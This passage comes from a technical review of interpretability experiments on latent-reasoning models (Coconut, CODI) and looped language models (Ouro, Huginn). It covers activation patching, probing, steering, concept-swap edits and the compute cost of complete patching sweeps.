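The researchers also cut the thoughts short after each step and made the model answer. On CommonsenseQA, most of the questions a model could solve were solved within the first few thoughts, while on GSM8K the total often kept rising until the sixth. They counted a question as solved from the first step with a correct answer, even if a later answer was wrong, so the total can't fall. Six independent guesses among CommonsenseQA's five options would include the correct one 74% of the time. The models' attempts are far from independent, but some of the rise may still come from having several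 tries.

### Influence that skips steps

Li and colleagues measured how one thought affects another by zeroing a thought $t$ and having the model answer after a later thought $s$. They compared the model's probabilities for the words of the correct answer with those from an unaltered run, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. They repeated this for all 15 pairs of an earlier and a later thought to produce a table of influence.

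For comparison, the researchers divided written reasoning into up to six steps and intervened on the hidden state at the end of each. In the models that reasoned in writing, at least 60% of the total influence was between neighbouring steps. If all 15 pairs of steps had equal influence, the figure would be 33%. The Coconut and CODI models had a much smaller share of influence between neighbouring steps and a larger share between distant ones. In Coconut, an early thought often had its strongest effect on the answer that followed the last thought. CODI's results varied more between language models.

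A transformer can easily skip steps in this way, because the last position can read the keys and values of the first thought directly. But the experiment doesn't establish that the influence takes this route. Zeroing the first thought might instead change the second, and the change might pass along the chain and affect the answer only at the end. A two-stage patch, which alters the first thought and then restores the thoughts in between, would settle this. The comparison with written reasoning is also uneven, because a written step contains several words, and changing the state at the last word leaves the others available.

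### Early commitment in the output

The same researchers examined when a model settles on an answer, using StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions. They sampled several answers to each question and kept the questions that the model sometimes answered yes and sometimes no. At each thought, they scored the model by taking the smaller of its probabilities for yes and no. The score is 0.5 when the model is evenly divided and 0.05 when it gives yes a probability of 0.95.

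When Li and colleagues calculated the score from the model's output probabilities, it was low at every thought, so the output strongly favoured one answer from the start. The score from probes was considerably higher and dropped only at the last thought. It was also higher for CODI than for Coconut. They conclude that the output settles on one answer early, while the representation keeps the alternative available until later.

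The low output scores are good evidence of an early preference in what the model would output. The probe scores are harder to interpret because a trained probe gives probabilities close to 0.5 when it can't predict the final answer, whether the state holds two competing answers or nothing relevant. Thoughts normally involve no random sampling, so if the randomness entered only when the model wrote its answer, the thoughts before a yes and a no would be identical, and no probe could tell them apart. The researchers also didn't edit the less likely answer to see if later thoughts could still use it. The gap between the two sets of scores is therefore a difference in what an observer can decode, and it remains unclear whether the model can use the less likely answer.

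### When CODI computes in order

Sequential arithmetic gives a clearer view, because every intermediate result is known. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* describes experiments on a small CODI model with three layers and six thoughts. It receives numbers $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ and has to compute

$$s_1 = x_1, \qquad s_t = s_{t-1}\,x_t + 1 \pmod{50},$$

where "mod 50" means taking the remainder after division by 50. For the inputs 3, 4 and 7, the intermediate result is $s_2 = 3 \times 4 + 1 = 13$. The answer is $s_3 = 13 \times 7 + 1 = 92$, which leaves 42. This is a two-hop problem because it applies the rule twice.

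The researchers changed one input and then restored hidden states from the original run, one position and one depth at a time. The 12 positions were the three inputs, a marker that starts the thoughts, the six thoughts, the end marker and the answer position. With four depths at each position, there were 48 places to patch.

When $x_2$ was changed, patching the start marker after the second layer restored every answer. Patching the first thought restored about 80% of answers, patching the second restored about 70% in the earlier layers, and patching later thoughts restored none. When $x_3$ was changed, patching the thoughts had no effect, but patching the answer position after the second layer restored every answer. The model therefore uses its thoughts for the intermediate result $s_2$, takes $x_3$ almost directly from the prompt, and combines the two when it answers.

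Two further experiments tested where the model uses $s_2$. One replaced the hidden state at a single position with the state from a problem with the same $x_3$ but a different $s_2$. The other blocked the answer position from attending to any of the two markers and the thoughts except one chosen position.

| Position | Copying it produces the other problem's answer | Accuracy if the answer can read only this position |
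|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 90.1% | 4.9% |
| Thought 1 | 80.1% | 87% |
| Thought 2 | 71.5% | 97% |
| Thought 3 | About half of all answers change | 94% |
| Thought 4 | Not reported | 80% |
| Thought 5 | 0.5% | 47% |
| Thought 6 | 0% | 28% |
| End marker | 0% | 4% |

The columns differ because the interventions act on different routes. The answer barely reads the start marker directly, but changing the marker changes $s_2$ in every thought, because all of them come after it. The fifth thought's keys and values hold enough of $s_2$ to give the right answer 47% of the time when nothing else is available, but changing that thought alone has almost no effect, because the answer can still read the original content from thoughts 1 to 4.

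On three-hop problems, the model usually computes the two intermediate results in order. The first is readable early in the thoughts and the second near the end marker, and the effects of patching follow the same order. In some training runs, only the second result appeared.

In problems with four or more hops, the researchers could reliably decode only the last one or two intermediate results. In a five-hop problem, for example, they could read $s_4$ in the early thoughts and $s_5$ in the late ones, but not $s_2$ or $s_3$. This pattern held for problems with up to 31 hops, and giving the model as many as 20 thoughts did not produce a longer sequence of readable results.

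The arithmetic makes such a shortcut possible. If $x_t$ is 10, then $s_t$ can only be 1, 11, 21, 31 or 41, so most of the earlier history no longer matters. In general, an update loses information whenever $x_t$ shares a factor with 50, as 29 of the 49 possible inputs do. About 93% of sequences have at least one such input among their last three. A model can therefore do fairly well by keeping a rough summary of the past and computing the last few steps.

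With a prime number such as 41 in place of 50, every update keeps all the information, so this shortcut is not available. Accuracy then fell sharply on the longer problems, and the last intermediate result could no longer be decoded from the thoughts. This is a failure to learn the task rather than a different way of solving it. The researchers found the same contrast when they replaced the arithmetic with arbitrary lookup tables and varied how many of the tables merged different states.

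These experiments suggest that a very small model computes two or three hops in order. For longer problems, the missing intermediate results are weaker evidence of a shortcut, because the model could hold them in a form that neither the probes nor its own output layer can read. The shortcut also depends partly on CODI's training. Removing only the matching term from the loss left the late results readable, but also removing the written reasoning made them unreadable.

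### The claim that thoughts alternate between storing and computing

The earlier paper *Scratchpad Thinking* reports a more regular pattern, in which CODI's even-numbered thoughts store numbers and its odd-numbered thoughts operate on them. Interventions on numerical features did the most damage at even steps, and when the model was made to answer early, its accuracy jumped after odd steps.

An informal study posted on a forum found something similar in a CODI model based on Llama with 1 billion parameters. On problems with two intermediate results, the third and fifth thought vectors (steps 2 and 4 when counting from zero) held one result each. Replacing either vector with an average from problems with the same intermediate result left accuracy unchanged, while using an average from problems with a different result lowered it. Neither replacement had an effect at the other positions. A follow-up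 post also found that the answers it searched for were easiest to decode at the third and fifth vectors.

Aswal and colleagues tested whether such patterns are specific to latent reasoning. Their most useful control is a model trained on the same schedule as Coconut, but with fixed, learned "pause" tokens in place of the thoughts. It has extra positions for computation but never feeds a hidden vector back as an input. In another control, they disrupted Coconut's training schedule by mixing in other stages 30% of the time. They also inserted thought positions into a GPT-2 model trained only to write out its reasoning.

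On GSM8K, the researchers converted each thought into its most likely words and checked whether these included an intermediate result from the written solution. The pause model produced matches more often overall than CODI. Coconut, Coconut with the disturbed schedule, and the model trained only on written reasoning all showed an alternation like CODI's, although its size and timing varied. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Llama, the strict alternation disappeared even in CODI.

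A well-known claim about Coconut also lost its main support. The Coconut paper interpreted the model's thoughts on ProsQA, a task of following links through a graph, as a search that keeps several routes open and gradually concentrates on the right one. The pause model, which feeds nothing back, showed the same pattern. The pattern reversed when the schedule was disturbed, even though the feedback remained.

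Aswal and colleagues could decode the same alternation in control models, so it isn't evidence that feedback or CODI's matching loss creates a special reasoning process. But they did not repeat the interventions on numerical features in those models, so the controls don't show that the alternation is irrelevant to CODI's answers. CODI might have learned to alternate from written solutions, which switch between numbers and operations, and might still use the alternation to reach its answers. The alternation may therefore correctly describe one CODI model on one kind of problem. It doesn't hold for CODI in general, since the intermediate result was readable in all six thoughts of the small arithmetic model.

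*Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026) reports that CODI's thoughts settle into two clusters and move between them, while Coconut's keep spreading out. Two clusters would be consistent with an alternation. A tendency to converge might also explain why zeroing a thought changed fewer answers in CODI than in Coconut. But this finding again describes only where the states go, and it needs the same controls.

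### How much the thoughts contribute

The more general claim that thoughts affect the answer still holds for arithmetic. Aswal and colleagues tested the models on GSM8K with all the thoughts removed.

| Model | GPT-2, with thoughts | GPT-2, thoughts removed | Llama, with thoughts | Llama, thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 35.7% | 7.7% | 33.2% | 12.1% |
| CODI | 41.8% | 25.6% | 44.6% | 23.5% |
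| Pause tokens, no feedback | 26.4% | 21.4% | 26.8% | 3.9% |
| Coconut, disturbed schedule | 30.8% | 39.1% | 51.7% | 49.4% |

On the graph task, removing the thoughts changed accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points in every model except the GPT-2 version of Coconut with a disturbed schedule, whose accuracy fell by 4.2 points. Patching the thoughts had no effect, while patching the prompt largely restored the original behaviour. Coconut's 98% success on this task is therefore not evidence that it reasons in its thoughts.

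Even on arithmetic, a large drop doesn't prove that the feedback matters. The Llama pause model's score fell from 26.8% to 3.9%, although it has no feedback. Removing the thoughts takes away extra positions for computation and also puts the model in a situation that may not have occurred in training. The disturbed Coconut models had been trained on other stages, including some with more written reasoning, which may be why they still performed so well.

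A fairer baseline is a model that has also learned to answer without thoughts. The informal study trained one network to answer directly, with written reasoning, or with thoughts. On GSM8K it scored 36.7% when it answered directly and 41.6% with thoughts, a gain of about five percentage points. This is much less than the 21 points that the Llama version of CODI lost when Aswal and colleagues removed its thoughts. On CommonsenseQA, the thoughts gave the network no benefit.

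Patching gives better evidence than removal because it leaves the thoughts in place. Aswal and colleagues ran each model on one problem and patched in hidden states from a second problem with a different answer. Patching a single thought on GSM8K had a small effect. Patching all the thoughts moved the GPT-2 versions of Coconut and CODI closer to their output on the second problem than any other patch. In the Llama versions, this worked for CODI but had a negligible effect on Coconut. Thoughts can therefore outweigh a conflicting prompt, although this depends on the task, the training method and the underlying language model.

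### Steering early thoughts

If thoughts influence the answer, it should be possible to steer them. In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) did this in models that feed their vectors back as Coconut does. They edited an early thought without changing the vector's length, either by rotating it towards a state that supports the correct answer or by moving it one small step along the gradient that makes this answer more likely.

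| Intervention | Answers changed | Change in log-probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all thoughts | 10.7% | −0.15 |
| Keep only the first thought | 8.7% | −0.12 |
| Rotate an early thought | 21.5% | +0.85 |
| One gradient step | 24.1% | +1.02 |
| Use all the thoughts from another problem | 2.5% | −0.05 |

An increase of 1.02 in log-probability makes the correct answer about 2.8 times as likely. But the researchers had to know the correct answer to choose the direction, and a small step along that answer's gradient is almost certain to make it more likely. The edits show that an early thought can strongly affect the output, but not that the model had stored the relevant content there. They changed about twice as many answers as removing every thought did, so they must have introduced an influence that the original thoughts did not have.

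The transplant also gives little support to the idea that thoughts carry a plan from one problem to another, since only 2.5% of answers changed. Chang and colleagues take a directional score of 48.3% as a sign that the transplanted thoughts moved the model towards the other problem's answer. If the score is the share of cases in which that answer became more likely, random changes would be expected to give about 50%.

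They also report that edits based on their probes, made while the model runs and without retraining, consistently improved accuracy in models with up to 8 billion parameters. These gains are separate from the percentages in the table, which show how often answers changed after edits that used the correct answer.

Another forum experiment tried to steer the CODI model based on Llama, with much less success. The experimenter averaged the thought vectors at each step and used the difference between two steps' averages as a steering direction. Adding it to the thought vectors made the model less accurate than no steering, and at the later thoughts it did no better than replacing the vectors with random ones. The experimenter also added similar differences directly to the stored keys and values. Most did worse than random replacement, but some improved accuracy.

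Scale alone probably doesn't explain why the two experiments differ. Chang and colleagues tested larger models, but Li and colleagues found that zeroing a thought had less effect in stronger models, which suggests steering should get harder with size. The training methods also differed, and no one has compared the two kinds of steering on the same model.

The choice of direction is a more convincing explanation. The gradient of the correct answer is specific to each question, whereas the difference between the average third and fifth thoughts mostly reflects how those steps differ across all questions. There is no reason to expect that difference to move the model towards the right number for a particular question.

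The site of the edit may also matter. Edited keys and values affect the answer directly, whereas an edited vector affects it only after the model has processed that vector at another position, where the unedited prompt and earlier thoughts are also available. This could explain why some of the forum edits worked only on keys and values, but the experimenter tried many pairs of steps and strengths, and some would probably have beaten the baseline by chance.

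Tests with random directions cast doubt on strong steering in general. For each thought, Aswal and colleagues found the directions to which the training loss was most sensitive. On GSM8K, deleting the content along those directions lowered the models' accuracy, while deleting content along the same number of random directions had no effect. But when they amplified the content by up to 100 times, the random directions changed about as many answers as the sensitive ones. Chang and colleagues report no random edits of the same size alongside their own, so it is unclear how much the 21.5% and 24.1% they report depend on the direction.

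The informal patching study is a better test of steering because the researchers predicted a specific wrong answer. They replaced the fifth thought with an average vector representing a different second intermediate result, and calculated the final answer that should follow. The model gave that answer much more often than after a random replacement, though still in a minority of cases. The prompt still supported the original answer, and the researchers had changed only one vector.

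## Language models that repeat their layers: Ouro and Huginn

Looped language models repeat their layers over the existing positions, whereas Coconut and CODI add a position for each latent thought. Most research on how looped models work internally has used Ouro and Huginn, which differ in ways that affect every intervention.

| | Ouro-2.6B | Huginn-0125 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2.6 billion | 3.5 billion |
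| Repeated layers | All 48 | A core of 4, between 2 opening and 2 closing layers |
| Repetitions | 4 | Adjustable, 16 in most experiments |
| Layer applications per pass | 192 | 68 |
| Starting state | The embedded text | Random numbers |
| Input injection | No | Yes, at every repetition |
| What training scores | The prediction after every loop | The final prediction, after a varying number of repetitions |

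Researchers usually call one pass through Ouro's layers a loop and one pass through Huginn's core a recurrence. After the first loop, Ouro has information about the text only in its hidden state, so it can restore edited content only from the unedited parts of that state. Huginn can also recompute that content from $e$, the fixed encoding of the text that its opening layers produce.

### Reading the states without changing them

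Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, looked for step-by-step arithmetic in Huginn. They gave it questions such as (9 + 8) × 2, told it to answer without writing any reasoning, and decoded its intermediate states in two ways. The logit lens applies the model's output layer directly to a state. The coda lens first passes the state through the two closing layers.

The two methods often disagreed about the same state. After the core's fourth layer, the logit lens gave words like "friendships" while the coda lens gave almost only numbers. After the first layer, the logit lens gave mostly numbers and the coda lens gave words like "answer". So not finding a number with one method is weak evidence that the state lacks it.

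Lu and colleagues then tracked how prominent the intermediate result and the final answer became across recurrences on 67 questions that Huginn answered correctly. If Huginn worked in steps, the intermediate result should have become prominent first. Instead, both rose quickly in the first few recurrences, with the final answer ahead. Extra recurrences also helped little on GSM8K, where accuracy rose from 3.1% with 4 recurrences to 4.9% with 32, compared with 24.9% when Huginn could write out its reasoning. Lu and colleagues caution that their methods may miss subtler latent reasoning, and they suggest activation patching as a next step.

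Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, ran four looped models for up to 128 recurrences. In Huginn and two others, the state after each layer soon became nearly the same from one recurrence to the next. Different layers settled at different values, so the state repeated the same cycle on every pass. The state of the fourth, the smaller Ouro-1.4B, kept drifting. In untrained models, no design settled without input injection. Most settled with it, but Ouro's arrangement of normalisation layers prevented settling.

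The drift may not occur in the larger Ouro model. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) found in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* that 93–96% of tokens settled within six loops in Ouro-2.6B, compared with 10–19% in Ouro-1.4B. Their criterion for settling was looser, requiring only that the last changes in the state be less than a quarter the size of the first.

Settling matters for interventions because a network that reaches the same cycle from many starting points will probably return to it after an edit. Blayney and colleagues give a linear approximation:

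$$h_t \approx A\,h_{t-1} + B\,e.$$

Two runs with the same text but different states then differ by $A^k$ times the original difference after $k$ recurrences, because the terms with $e$ cancel. The largest eigenvalue of $A$ determines how much the difference shrinks per recurrence in the long run. Its size is 0.24 in Huginn, and at that rate two recurrences would leave about 6% of an edit. How long an edit actually lasts has to be measured by editing the state, because the formula omits the core's nonlinear layers. Blayney and colleagues also warn that the formula doesn't strictly hold for Huginn, which rescales its state at every layer.

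### The Jacobian lens and its range

In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid edited the states of both models and, for comparison, those of Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer with 64 layers. To find directions to edit, they used a method that Gurnee and colleagues had developed for ordinary transformers. The Jacobian lens takes the Jacobian between two layer applications, the table of slopes introduced earlier, and averages it over many texts:

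$$J_v = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{target}}}{\partial h_v}\right],$$

where $v$ is one of the layer applications in the unrolled model and the target is a later one. Multiplying the state at $v$ by $J_v$ estimates what that state contributes at the target, and the output layer then translates the result into words. The lens also works in reverse. For each word, it gives the direction at $v$ in which a small push would, on average, raise that word's score most. Wang and Reid fitted their lenses on 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each.

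The average Jacobian becomes less informative as the distance to the target grows. If a push raises a number at the target by 1 in one text and lowers it by 1 in another, the average slope is zero even though the push has an effect in both. Close to the target, different texts give similar slopes, but across tens of layers the slopes diverge and mostly cancel. In Ouro, the average Jacobian's size (scaled by the width of the state) falls from 1.24 one layer before the target to 0.13–0.3 more than a loop away. Qwen shows a similar decline over the same number of layers, so the decline isn't specific to looped models.

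The averaging can preserve a few directions on which texts agree. Wang and Reid tested this with the prompt "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is", which never mentions Italy. In Qwen, the lens carried "Italy" across 39 layers. In Ouro, it carried "Italy" from the middle of a loop to the end of the same loop, but not from the middle of loop 2 to the middle of loop 3, although both of those states contained the concept.

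Their explanation is that training makes Ouro convert its conclusions at the end of each loop into a form the output layer can use, and that the next loop has to convert them back. They describe the content as destroyed at the boundary between loops and then derived again. The lens result supports a narrower claim, that an average linear map doesn't carry the concept across. Loop 3 receives only the state at the end of loop 2, so that state must contain either Italy in another form or enough of the prompt to work out Italy again.

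The researchers therefore fitted several lenses for each model. In Ouro, they gave each loop its own target. These lenses showed words such as "boots" and "footwear" at loop 1, and already showed "Italy" at loop 2. In Huginn, they placed targets at recurrences 4, 8, 12 and 16. On a question about the capital of the country famous for sushi, "Tokyo" was readable from recurrence 2 or 3 to the end, but each lens showed it only in the one or two recurrences before its own target.

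Uneven gaps between targets can create a false trend. With only four lenses, the number of concepts seemed to grow over Huginn's recurrences because later states happened to be closer to a target. With a target at every recurrence, the number was nearly flat through the middle of the run. The lens also barely detects information that the model has stored but is not yet using, because it measures influence on the target.

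### One loop or all remaining loops

Wang and Reid's main experiment used prompts whose answers depend on an intermediate concept. For example, if the intermediate concept is France and the answer is Paris, an edit that replaces France with Italy should change the answer to Rome. The edit moves the state's content from the lens direction for the original concept to the direction for the new one. They applied it at every token and throughout the middle layers of a loop (roughly layers 24 to 40), so even a "single-loop" edit writes to the state many times.

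| Loops edited in Ouro | All 192 trials | Countries (of 48) | Months (of 48) | Animals (of 48) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 and 4 | 38% | 33 | 16 | 24 |
| 2 only | 21% | 31 | 0 | 9 |
| 3 only | 29% | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| 4 only | 25% | 30 | 12 | 6 |

A trial succeeded if the model gave the answer implied by the new concept. The other 48 trials used numbers, and none succeeded. Editing all three loops in Ouro worked nearly as often as the corresponding edit in Qwen, which worked in 42% of trials.

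Edits at loop 2 and loop 4 failed for different reasons. Wang and Reid ranked every possible next word at the end of each loop and tracked the original answer and the one the edit was meant to produce. In failed trials with an edit at loop 2 alone, later loops restored the original content. The new answer rose to a median rank of 7 after loop 2, then fell to 44 after loop 4, while the original answer returned to first place.

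Restoration can't explain failures at loop 4, because no later loop can undo the edit. Without any edit, the original answer usually ranked first by the end of loop 2, so it was well established when the loop 4 edit began. That edit raised the new answer only to a median rank of 11. Both problems partly apply to an edit at loop 3, because the original answer already leads and one later loop can undo the edit.

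Olszowiec and colleagues also found that answers form early. In the four versions of Ouro they tested and in two other models, 76–89% of the tokens in an answer already had their final top prediction after the first iteration.

Editing loop 4 alone, which changes the last writes before the answer, has a 25% success rate, too low to explain all of the sustained edit's success. The edits to earlier loops must have helped, probably by keeping the original answer from becoming established. In successful trials with all three loops edited, the original answer's median rank had dropped to 294 by the end of loop 4.

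The results by category do not all fit Wang and Reid's rule that an edit has to cover every remaining loop. For countries, editing loop 2 alone worked 31 times, and editing all three loops worked 33 times. Nearly all the benefit of a sustained edit came from months and animals. The researchers note that the lens directions for countries are well separated (an average cosine similarity of 0.36), while those for months overlap more (0.67). But the directions for animals are almost as separate as those for countries (0.39), and single-loop edits mostly failed for animals, as they did for months.

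Doubling the strength of the sustained edit lowered its success rate from 38% to 7%, so an edit can also fail because it is too strong.

### Removing one direction or ten

Wang and Reid also removed content and counted how many answers stayed correct. In one version, they projected out the lens direction for the concept in the question. In a wider version, they removed the ten word directions at each layer and position that best reconstructed the state there in an unedited run. They called the stretch of recurrences before each of Huginn's lens targets a window.

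| Correct answers kept | One direction | Ten directions |
|---|---|---|
| Ouro, loops 2 to 4 | 30 of 42 | 0 of 42 |
| Ouro, loop 2 only | 42 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| Ouro, loop 4 only | 32 of 42 | 0 of 42 |
| Huginn, all windows | 17 of 28 | 1 of 28 |
| Huginn, second-to-last window only | 28 of 28 | 27 of 28 |
| Huginn, last window only | 17 of 28 | 0 of 28 |

The researchers ran two controls. Removing the direction for an unrelated word changed no answers in either model. Removing ten random word directions left 37 of 42 answers correct in Ouro and 26 of 28 in Huginn.

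The wider ablation suggests that Ouro's 42 out of 42 result reflects restoration of the concept at loop 3, rather than the concept being unimportant at loop 2. When the researchers removed one direction, the rest of the state still held enough related content for loop 3 to recover the concept, but when they removed ten, it usually didn't. The control removed ten random directions, which contain less of the state than the ten that best fit it, so part of the additional damage may simply reflect a larger change.

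In Huginn, by contrast, removing ten directions in the second-to-last window changed only one answer, although the same operation in the last window changed all 28. Huginn may have recovered the content from its injected input, which a wider edit of the state leaves in place.

Concept swaps in Huginn followed the same pattern. They worked in 25 of 192 trials whether the researchers edited the last three windows or only the last one, with the same number of successes in each category. Editing only the second-to-last window worked in 5 trials. Wang and Reid attribute this to the lens's short range, since a direction is reliable only near its own target. But the second-to-last window had its own lens, so the direction should have been reliable there. Later recurrences could instead have replaced the edited content with content computed from the input. The researchers tested this by changing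 the input itself.

### Replacing the injected input

In the first test, Wang and Reid let Huginn run normally up to a chosen recurrence and then weakened the injected encoding for the rest of the run. With the encoding at 75% of its normal strength, Huginn still gave the original next word for at least seven of eight prompts. At 25% or less, it did so for none, even when the weakening affected only the last four of the sixteen recurrences. When they removed the encoding from recurrence 8 onward, the correct answer's median rank fell from 11 to 2,749 within one recurrence, then to about 40,000, which is no better than chance.

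The state therefore couldn't preserve the answer without the encoded text. However, Huginn always receives the encoded text in normal use, so removing it may have disrupted the core in other ways. Even a network that had stored the answer could fail if half of its usual input were replaced with zeros.

The second test avoids this problem by replacing the encoding with one from another real prompt. The researchers used three pairs of prompts that had equal length and differed in one word. They swapped the encodings in both directions, starting at various recurrences. In all 30 configurations, Huginn gave the answer to the new prompt, even with swaps from recurrence 12 onwards, long after the original answer had become readable. The old answer faded within about two recurrences, and the new one came close to first place within about four.

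This is equivalent to patching the complete state from one prompt's run into a run on the other prompt, because from recurrence 12 the network has the first prompt's state and the second prompt's injected input. In a network without input injection, such a patch has to produce the source run's answer, but here the copied state had no lasting effect on the answer.

Huginn seems to recompute the answer at each recurrence, with a memory of about two recurrences. If it had computed "Tokyo" by recurrence 3 and then stored it, changing the input at recurrence 12 should have left the stored answer in place. "Tokyo" stays readable throughout an ordinary run because the input never changes.

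The swap result would also fit a network that stores an answer and overwrites it whenever a conflicting input arrives. The first test counts against this, since the answer disappeared there without any conflicting prompt. The 30 configurations come from only three pairs of prompts, so they don't show how widely the result applies. A useful further test would replace just the informative word with a neutral one, leaving a normal input that no longer supports any particular answer.

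This behaviour is unsurprising given how Huginn was trained. Each run starts from a random state and the number of recurrences varies, so the model has to learn to reach the right prediction from almost any starting state. That may include a state left over from another prompt.

### Redirecting existing content and adding new content

Two of Wang and Reid's other experiments seem to give opposite results for Huginn. In the first, they let the model compute a concept, then swapped it for another just before the model would have named it. The new concept appeared among Huginn's five most likely words in 124 of 126 trials, or 98%. The same test worked in 80% of trials with Ouro and 69% with Qwen.

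In the second experiment, the researchers added a concept that the model wasn't computing and asked the model what it was thinking of. None of the 97 concepts they added to Huginn reached its 100 most likely words at any strength. At the highest strength, the median rank improved from 40,666 to 16,258, still far too low for Huginn to name the concept. In Ouro, the added concept became the most likely word in 31% of trials, while Qwen never named an added concept.

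The strongest push improved the rank of the concept "lightning" from 7,524 to 8 in Ouro, from 10,533 to 189 in Qwen and from 15,969 to 3,151 in Huginn.

Wang and Reid link the ability to name new concepts to Ouro's training, which scores a prediction after every loop. This is consistent with the results for the three models, but only one of them was trained this way. The swaps also covered every token, including the one where the model produces its answer, while the added concepts covered only the user's instruction. Their content therefore had to reach a later position through attention before it could affect the answer.

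In Huginn, this transfer would have to happen before the model recomputed the edited state from the unchanged text. The contrast between 98% and zero may therefore partly reflect how far the content had to move. Adding the new concepts at the answer position as well would show how much of the contrast is due to this distance. The high score for redirecting content is also weaker evidence about memory than it appears, because the model was already about to name a concept and the edits reached the position where it would do so.

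### Separating design from training

Ouro and Huginn differ in input injection, training objectives, how much of the network repeats, and many details of their training data and methods. Because the experiments used only one pre-trained model of each design, they can't show which difference causes which result. Wang and Reid also tested a version of Ouro with further training in reasoning, where the sustained edit worked in 35% of trials and the edit at loop 2 in 17%. The pattern therefore persisted after additional training, but both versions come from the same original model.

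Huginn's low success rate of 13% also partly reflects failure at the task itself. Without any edit, it answered only 28 of the 64 concept-swap prompts correctly, compared with 42 for Ouro. If a model can't produce Paris from France, replacing France with Italy can't be expected to produce Rome. The ablations avoid this problem because they used only questions that each model had answered correctly.

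Olszowiec and colleagues tested eight models with 1 to 3.5 billion parameters by adding random noise to the starting state at the last position of the prompt. The five models without input injection, four versions of Ouro and LoopUS, produced broken or unrelated text once the noise was four times as long as the state. Huginn and two other models with input injection produced no more broken answers than usual, even when the noise was fifty times as long as the state.

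The results split by whether a model uses input injection, which supports the idea that models with injection don't depend on their earlier state. But those models always start from random numbers, so adding noise at the start resembles their training conditions. In the other models, the noise damages the encoded text. The experiment therefore doesn't test what happens to an edit made halfway through a run.

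Experiments that change one part of training at a time give better evidence about causes. Massoli and colleagues trained small models that loop four or eight times to memorise facts about invented people. When training scored only the last loop, the facts took between 2.0 and 6.8 loops to become almost fully readable. When it scored every loop, with a separate output adjustment for each, the facts were almost fully readable after the first loop in all eight configurations. Ouro's early answers could therefore come from how it was scored in training rather than from its architecture. These experiments didn't test whether later loops would undo an edit.

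Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, changed the architecture in stages from Ouro's design to Huginn's. They trained each version from scratch with 730 million parameters and the same amount of text. In models that repeated only their middle layers, adding input injection raised the score on BBH, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, from 48.3% to 54.9%, but lowered the score on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, from 32.8% to 29.2%. They also compared the complete Ouro and Huginn designs in models with 8 billion parameters, of which 0.8 billion are active for each token.

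These scores don't show how the models store content, but such pairs are well suited to an intervention study. If the same late edits lasted much longer in one of two models that differed only in input injection, that would be good evidence that injection caused the difference.

### The cost of a complete search

Wang and Reid chose their sites with a lens and then edited many layers and tokens together. A complete sweep would instead patch each layer application at each token in a separate run and record the answer. For a text of 100 tokens, Ouro's 192 layer applications would require 19,200 runs. Huginn at 16 recurrences has 68 layer applications and would require 6,800 runs, similar to the 6,400 for Qwen's 64 layers. Each extra recurrence in Huginn adds 400 runs, so the total at 64 recurrences is 26,000.

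These figures are for a single pair of prompts and for patches at one site. Since editing one loop and sustaining the edit over several can give different results, a researcher may want to try every stretch of consecutive loops. Four loops have 10 such stretches, and sixteen recurrences have 136. Patching each repeated layer over each stretch, one token at a time, would take 48,000 runs in Ouro and 54,400 in Huginn. With 64 recurrences, Huginn would have 2,080 stretches and need 832,000 runs.

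A researcher can save some computation by starting each run at the patched layer and reusing everything before it. The lens can also help choose where to patch. In Huginn, lenses fitted for recurrences 8 and 12 were almost identical when compared at the same distance from their targets (cosine similarity 0.9991), so a researcher could fit one lens and use it throughout the core. But a shared lens doesn't guarantee that a patch has the same effect at every recurrence, because the state and the number of remaining recurrences differ.

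Replacing the injected input is a useful first test because it takes far less compute. If the answer matches the new input even when the swap begins at recurrence 12, the state before that point has no lasting effect on the answer. For such prompts, more than 4,000 of the 6,800 runs in the complete sweep would patch states that the network is about to overwrite.
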